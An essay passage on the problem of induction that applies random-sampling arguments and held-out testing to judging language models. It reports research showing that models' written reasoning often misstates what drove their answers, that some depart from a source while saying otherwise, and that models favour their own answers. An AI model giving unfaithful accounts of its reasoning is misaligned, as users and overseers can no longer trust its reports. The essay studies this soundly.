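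The bismuth example seems to contain a general rule. Elements are generally uniform, so this element is probably uniform. That inference moves from what holds in most cases to what probably holds in one, and it looks the same in every subject. William Peden proposed in 2019 that Norton add such a rule to his theory, but Norton was wary. The critics may well be right that some general rule survives, but it would not help with Hume's problem because the minority forecaster can accept it too. The rule applies only once we know what holds in most cases, including the unobserved ones, and the forecasters disagree about those.

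Worrall's alternative is a sophisticated form of testing theories by their consequences. He would still have to explain how it distinguishes the steady hypothesis from the switching one, since the two have had the same consequences so far.

### Rankings within a subject

Norton thinks the justification of induction consists of all the particular justifications in the sciences, and that induction as a whole needs no further justification. He compares the search for one to the vitalists' search for a special ingredient that makes matter alive. Biologists found only many chemical processes working together.

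If Norton is right, we can't rank induction above counter-induction in general, but only for a given subject, using facts about it. The majority forecaster, who expects a vending machine that has usually worked to work again, ranks first if an attendant refills the machine. The minority forecaster, who expects it to fail, ranks first if the machine is about to run out. A ranking may also stop holding when circumstances change, for example if the attendant goes on holiday.

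Ranking forecasters by a licensing fact means assuming something in advance that favours one of them. But "someone refills this machine every night" is a far smaller assumption than the uniformity of nature, and a person who doubts it can stay up and watch. Watching will show whether someone refills the machine on those nights, though they will need further facts to extend the conclusion to the next one.

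The theory is less useful to a person who has only the ten digits. Lange gave examples from astronomy and ecology of scientists who were in nearly this position, with hardly any theory of their subject, and argued that they were right to expect the patterns they saw to continue. Norton has to answer that they were relying on a hypothesis that still needed support. Someone who knows nothing about the source of the digits could adopt such a hypothesis in favor of either outcome.

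## Random samples and the tested confidence of language models

Someone who has only the ten digits has no local facts to justify a forecast. Donald Williams, an American philosopher, argued in 1947 that mathematics can justify one instead. Most large samples resemble the population they come from, so any particular large sample probably does too. David Stove, an Australian philosopher, improved the argument in 1986. Few philosophers have accepted it, but Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, call it "undoubtedly true".

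### From most samples to this one

Williams started from an inference that few people dispute. If 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red, the next ball someone takes out has a 99 per cent probability of being red. He then treated samples like balls. We can imagine a barrel that contains every possible sample of 1,000 ravens, and observing 1,000 ravens is like drawing one sample from it. The argument goes:

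1. Most large samples match their population, meaning that the share of black ravens in the sample is close to the share among all ravens.
2. Our 1,000 ravens are a large sample.
3. So our sample probably matches its population.
4. In our sample, 95 per cent of the ravens are black.
5. So probably about 95 per cent of all ravens are black.

Step 1 is a theorem that holds whatever colour ravens are, so the argument has no premise that nature is uniform. According to *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism*, Stove hoped that pure reasoning could make inductive conclusions probable. Hume's example of salty snow does not rule this out.

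The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a convenient version of the theorem in 1963. For n random draws, the chance that the share in the sample differs from the share in the population by t or more is at most

2e^(−2nt²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points, t is 0.05.

| Random draws | Bound on the chance of missing by 5 points or more |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 1.21 |
| 500 | 0.16 |
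| 1,000 | 0.0135 |
| 2,000 | 0.00009 |

With 1,000 draws, at most 1.4 per cent of samples differ from the population proportion by 5 percentage points or more. The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so 1,000 draws are enough for a million ravens or a billion. Stove used samples of 250,000 and found that at least 99 per cent of them come within one percentage point of the population proportion. Hoeffding's bound gives the same guarantee for samples of about 26,500.

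With 10 draws the bound is above 1, so it is uninformative. If half the days in a population have outcome 1, a ten-day sample is within 5 percentage points of the population's proportion only if it contains exactly five 1s, which happens about a quarter of the time. The ten-day record is therefore too short for Williams's argument, even if we treat it as a random sample.

### Usually right and probably right

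Ian Hacking and Patrick Maher objected to the step from "most samples match" to "this sample probably matches". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem shows that a method is usually right over many samples, but not that its conclusion about a particular sample is probable.

For example, suppose a factory makes a million machines that each produce a 1 or a 0 every day. The chance of a 1 is 0.9 for 1,000 of the machines and 0.5 for the others. A statistician watches each machine for ten days and concludes that its chance of a 1 is within 30 percentage points of the observed share of 1s. This conclusion is right for about 98 per cent of the machines. But consider only the machines that, like ours, produced nine 1s.

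| Chance of a 1 | Machines | Machines with nine 1s in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 999,000 | about 9,756 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | about 387 |

The statistician concludes that the chance is at least 0.6 for each of these machines, but this is true of only 387 of about 10,143, or 4 per cent.

A defender of Williams can reply that anyone who knows the factory's figures has a reason to think that this sample is misleading. That is true, but without the figures we still need some view of how common the different kinds of machine are. If we use Laplace's prior, the statistician's conclusion about a record with nine 1s has a probability of 97 per cent, but Williams's argument was supposed to work without a prior.

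A method can be worth following even if it is only usually right. Suppose someone draws 1,000 days at random from a million unexamined days, at least 55 per cent of which share the same outcome. There is at least a 98.6 per cent probability that the more common outcome in the sample is also the more common one in the population. When it is, a majority forecaster, who always predicts the sample's more common outcome, will be right on about 55 per cent or more of the remaining days. A minority forecaster, who always predicts the other outcome, will be right on about 45 per cent or fewer. If the outcomes are split more evenly, neither forecaster has much of an advantage. We can therefore rank the majority forecaster first if we assume that the draw was random, without assuming which outcome is more common or that the days resemble one another.

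### Whether the future is in the barrel

The first ten days were not drawn at random from a population that includes day eleven. Suppose that the switching hypothesis is true and that the population is the first twenty days, which then contain nine 1s and eleven 0s. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of these days, and only 11 of them include all nine 1s, so a random draw would hardly ever produce such a misleading sample. But a person who has to make a forecast after day ten can only have seen the first ten days, which are one of those 11 samples.

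Indurkhya (1990) argued in *Some remarks on the rationality of induction* that Stove's proof depends on an unstated assumption about randomness. According to Campbell and Franklin, he thought a conclusion about ravens from 8000 BC to AD 12,000 would need a sample spread evenly over all those years, which nobody can collect.

Campbell and Franklin answer that we can rely on a sample without knowing that it is random, as long as we have no reason to think it unrepresentative. Suppose a person decides to take ball number 85 from the barrel with 99 red balls. This method would pick the same ball every time, but the ball is still 99 per cent likely to be red unless the person has reason to think that number 85 is the exception. If a reliable friend says that it is, the probability falls. Campbell and Franklin see no a priori reason to think that samples close together in time are less representative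 than others. They add that most generalisations from such samples have not turned out to be false. This last point is a good reply to a biologist who worries about ravens, but it cannot answer Hume because it relies on induction's past record.

The essay on Stove's argument supports part of their reply with another example. Someone fills a tube with 100 white balls and paints one at random black. A person who always takes the ball at the left-hand end has a 99 per cent chance of getting a white one, because the black ball's position is random even though the person's choice is not. In the same way, the earliest days could be a fair sample even though none of them comes from the future. The objection about the future therefore does not refute Stove's argument outright.

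But we would still need a reason to think that our sample is no more likely than any other to be misleading. The only one the essay finds is the principle of indifference, which gives conflicting answers. For instance, a person could be indifferent about whether a demon arranges misleading samples, and so give the demon a probability of 1/2. That person cannot also be 99 per cent sure that the sample matches. Campbell and Franklin would dismiss the demon as a bare possibility, and most people would agree. With the ten-day record, though, dismissing a switch after day ten as a bare possibility assumes what we wanted to show. Spreading belief evenly over every arrangement of the 1s and 0s means treating the days as exchangeable, so the argument needs much the same assumption as de Finetti's theorem.

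### Random draws in machine learning

Engineers can often arrange the random draw that Williams's argument lacks. In a held-out test, they set aside some questions at random, train a program on the rest, and count how many of the reserved questions it answers correctly. If it gets 900 of 1,000 right, they can conclude that its accuracy on the whole collection is between 85 and 95 per cent, using a method that is wrong at most 1.4 per cent of the time. The method assumes that the draw was random and that the program had no access to the reserved questions. A program that had memorised them could get every one right and fail on other questions.

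The guarantee weakens if engineers use the same questions to choose the best of many programs, because one program may do well by luck. With M programs, the chance that any of them misses by t or more is at most M times Hoeffding's bound. For 1,000 programs and 1,000 questions this is above 13, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1, but about 2,400 questions bring it back down to 1.4 per cent. Such results are called PAC bounds, for "probably approximately correct", an approach the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. They hold if the test questions and the later ones are independent draws from the same source and the set of programs is limited. Other versions replace the number of programs with a measure of how flexible the programs are.

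Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single one. Suppose a program scores each possible diagnosis for a doctor, with higher scores for less plausible ones.

1. Collect 99 past cases in which doctors know the correct diagnosis, and note the score the program gave it.
2. Put the 99 scores in order and take the 90th lowest as the cut-off.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis that scores no higher than the cut-off.

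If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The list therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the correct diagnosis. Bayes used the same reasoning in his picture of points landing on a line. This probability holds even for a bad program, though its lists will be long.

The mathematics cannot show that the new patient is exchangeable with the old ones. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that all such guarantees depend on a condition that the method cannot check. The same limit applies when researchers adjust a language model's confidence using one set of questions and then apply the adjustment to another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that such a shift voids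 its guarantee. When the language of the questions changed, its method still left an average gap of 0.08 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw probabilities. A method can therefore still work without its guarantee, but researchers have to test whether it does.

### The reasons a model gives

Suppose someone asks a language model a medical question and wants to know why they should believe the answer. They could read the model's reasons, ask how confident it is, or check how often it has been right on a random sample of similar questions.

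Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers often take it as an account of how the model reached its answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), researchers have questioned this since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added hints to questions and found that models often followed them without mentioning them. Chen and colleagues found the same in 2025. In 2026, Boppana and colleagues found that models often continue to write out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

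Another test removes a step from the reasoning and counts it as necessary only if the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied this test to 16 models, using tasks such as school mathematics and judging whether a review is positive. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason, the figure was 74 to 88 per cent on five of six tasks but 24 per cent on medical questions. A low figure means that the written steps are a poor guide to what the answer depended on, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning is false, because a model might reconstruct a missing step.

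*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined tasks in which a model must stay faithful to a source, including sources that conflict with what it would otherwise write. In 65 per cent of its responses to such sources, Claude Sonnet argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in the output. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning this in its reasoning, while 81 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was faithful. Stated reasons are therefore more reliable for some models and tasks than for others.

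A user can test a model's stated reasons directly by changing the factor given as decisive. If the stated reason for recommending a drug is the patient's age, the user can change the age and see whether the recommendation changes as that reason implies. *Position* (2026) describes such tests and proposes using them to train models whose stated reasons match their behaviour.

Reasons that had no part in producing an answer can still be good reasons for believing it, as with a proof that someone has checked. But the reasons given for most medical answers contain further factual claims, which the reader also needs grounds for believing.

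### A model's rating of its own answer

The user could instead ask the model to grade its own answer. Thomas Reid's objection to asking a man whether he is honest applies here, because whatever fault led to a wrong answer may also lead the model to approve it.

Models tend to favour their own work. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this is hard to measure, since a model's own answer may really be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing how different models rank the same medical answer. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than the other judges did, even when the names were hidden. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than one per cent of judgements, but Qwen ranked them higher than the other judges did. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect, so models seem to favour a familiar kind of answer rather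 than their own name.

A model can also state a probability that its answer is correct. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that is right 79 per cent of the time and always states 79 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, usually by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence is no better than chance at separating the two and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

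*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following a preregistered plan. On average, the models were 88 per cent confident and right 79 per cent of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. In one set, the models predicted how long a person would live and stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. The true probabilities came from official American life tables. For guesses within one year, the models gave an average probability of 34 per cent, but the true figure was about 10 per cent. Over the whole set, the reasoning models were well calibrated on average, with 53.5 per cent confidence and a score of 54.2 per cent, while the other models were 66.5 per cent confident with a score of 52.8 per cent.

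*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including several newer ones, three times each on 200 multiple-choice questions written for the test and kept private. It scored each answer by the squared distance between the stated probability and the result, so lower scores are better. A person who guesses among four options and states 25 per cent has an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A user therefore cannot assume that a recent model's confidence is informative.

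### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found calibration was worse on complex and unfamiliar tasks. Open mathematical problems are an extreme case because nobody knows the answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. It then gave a probability of settling each one and worked on them for about three weeks.

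The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the model's average probability was 62 per cent, but it settled only 9, or 10 per cent. It would have scored better by stating 50 per cent every time. Its probabilities were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75 per cent, compared with 5 of the other 70.

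The model chose the conjectures itself, which probably made the gap larger. If a model's estimates are erratic, the problems it rates as promising will include many that it has rated too highly. But a calibrated model would still pass this test, because its 60 per cent forecasts would come true 60 per cent of the time however it chose the problems.

Sometimes even the ranking fails. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions from each of three medical tests and measured how strongly the model preferred its chosen answer to the next best.

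| Test | Answers right | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | 72% | 0.78 |
| Broader health and biology questions | 81% | 0.89 |
| Specialist questions | 15% | 0.51 |

On the specialist questions, the model's confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. She and her colleagues tried five ways of correcting it, but none raised the AUROC above 0.507. They also asked five larger models to state their confidence on 200 questions from each test. For Qwen3.7-Plus, the AUROC fell from 0.87 on the licensing questions to 0.61 on the specialist ones, and for GLM-5.1 it fell from 0.84 to 0.54. The pattern is less uniform than the paper suggests, because two of the five models' confidence was already nearly useless on the licensing questions. But a user who had learned to trust Qwen3.7-Plus's confidence on ordinary medical questions would have trusted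 it too much on specialist ones.

### Testing a model on a random sample

The user can instead rely on a test. Someone collects a large bank of questions of the relevant kind, draws 1,000 at random, puts them to the model, and has experts mark the answers without consulting the model. If 900 are right, Hoeffding's bound applies as in any held-out test. The inference is inductive, since its conclusion covers questions in the bank that nobody has put to the model. But because the draw is random, the inference doesn't need the premise that the questions resemble one another.

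Of the three grounds, only the experts' test avoids the circularity of relying on the model's assessment of itself. The experts would have given the model a low score if it had done badly, whereas an unreliable model can easily produce plausible reasons and high ratings. The test still relies on the experts' judgement and on a random-number generator that people trust because of its record. Using the result to predict how the model will do on new questions also raises Hume's problem.

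A test can also make the model's stated confidence useful. Once experts have marked enough answers, the user can check how often the model was right when it stated a given probability, and adjust later probabilities to match. In the study of open conjectures, the model gave eight problems a probability between 80 and 89 per cent and settled three of them. A user could therefore read "85 per cent" as closer to 38 per cent, though eight problems are far too few for a precise correction.

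The user also has to decide which questions count as similar. In *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, Williamson (2022) shows that a common rule for this, using the narrowest class with reliable figures, conflicts with standard Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a model gets 70 per cent of medical questions right in tests but only 15 per cent of specialist ones, and nobody has measured the non-specialist questions separately.

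1. For a medical question of unknown type, the rule gives 70 per cent.
2. For a specialist question, it gives 15 per cent.
3. For a non-specialist question, the narrowest class with a figure is all medical questions, so it gives 70 per cent.
4. The figure for a question of unknown type must be an average of the other two, weighted by how likely each type is.
5. An average of 15 and 70 is 70 only if specialist questions have probability zero.

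In this case, testing non-specialist questions separately would remove the conflict. But every question also belongs to narrower classes, such as questions about rare diseases in children, and nobody can test every class. Williamson's solution is a non-standard form of Bayesianism.

To apply the result to the next question, the user has to assume that the question is as good as a random draw from the bank and that the model is the one the experts tested. Neither assumption follows from the test score, but both concern local facts of the kind Norton describes, which people can investigate. For instance, a hospital can find out whether the developer has updated the model and whether its doctors have begun to ask about rarer diseases. It can also have experts mark the answers to a fresh random sample of each month's questions. That would reveal a decline soon after it began, but the next question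 will always come after the latest sample.
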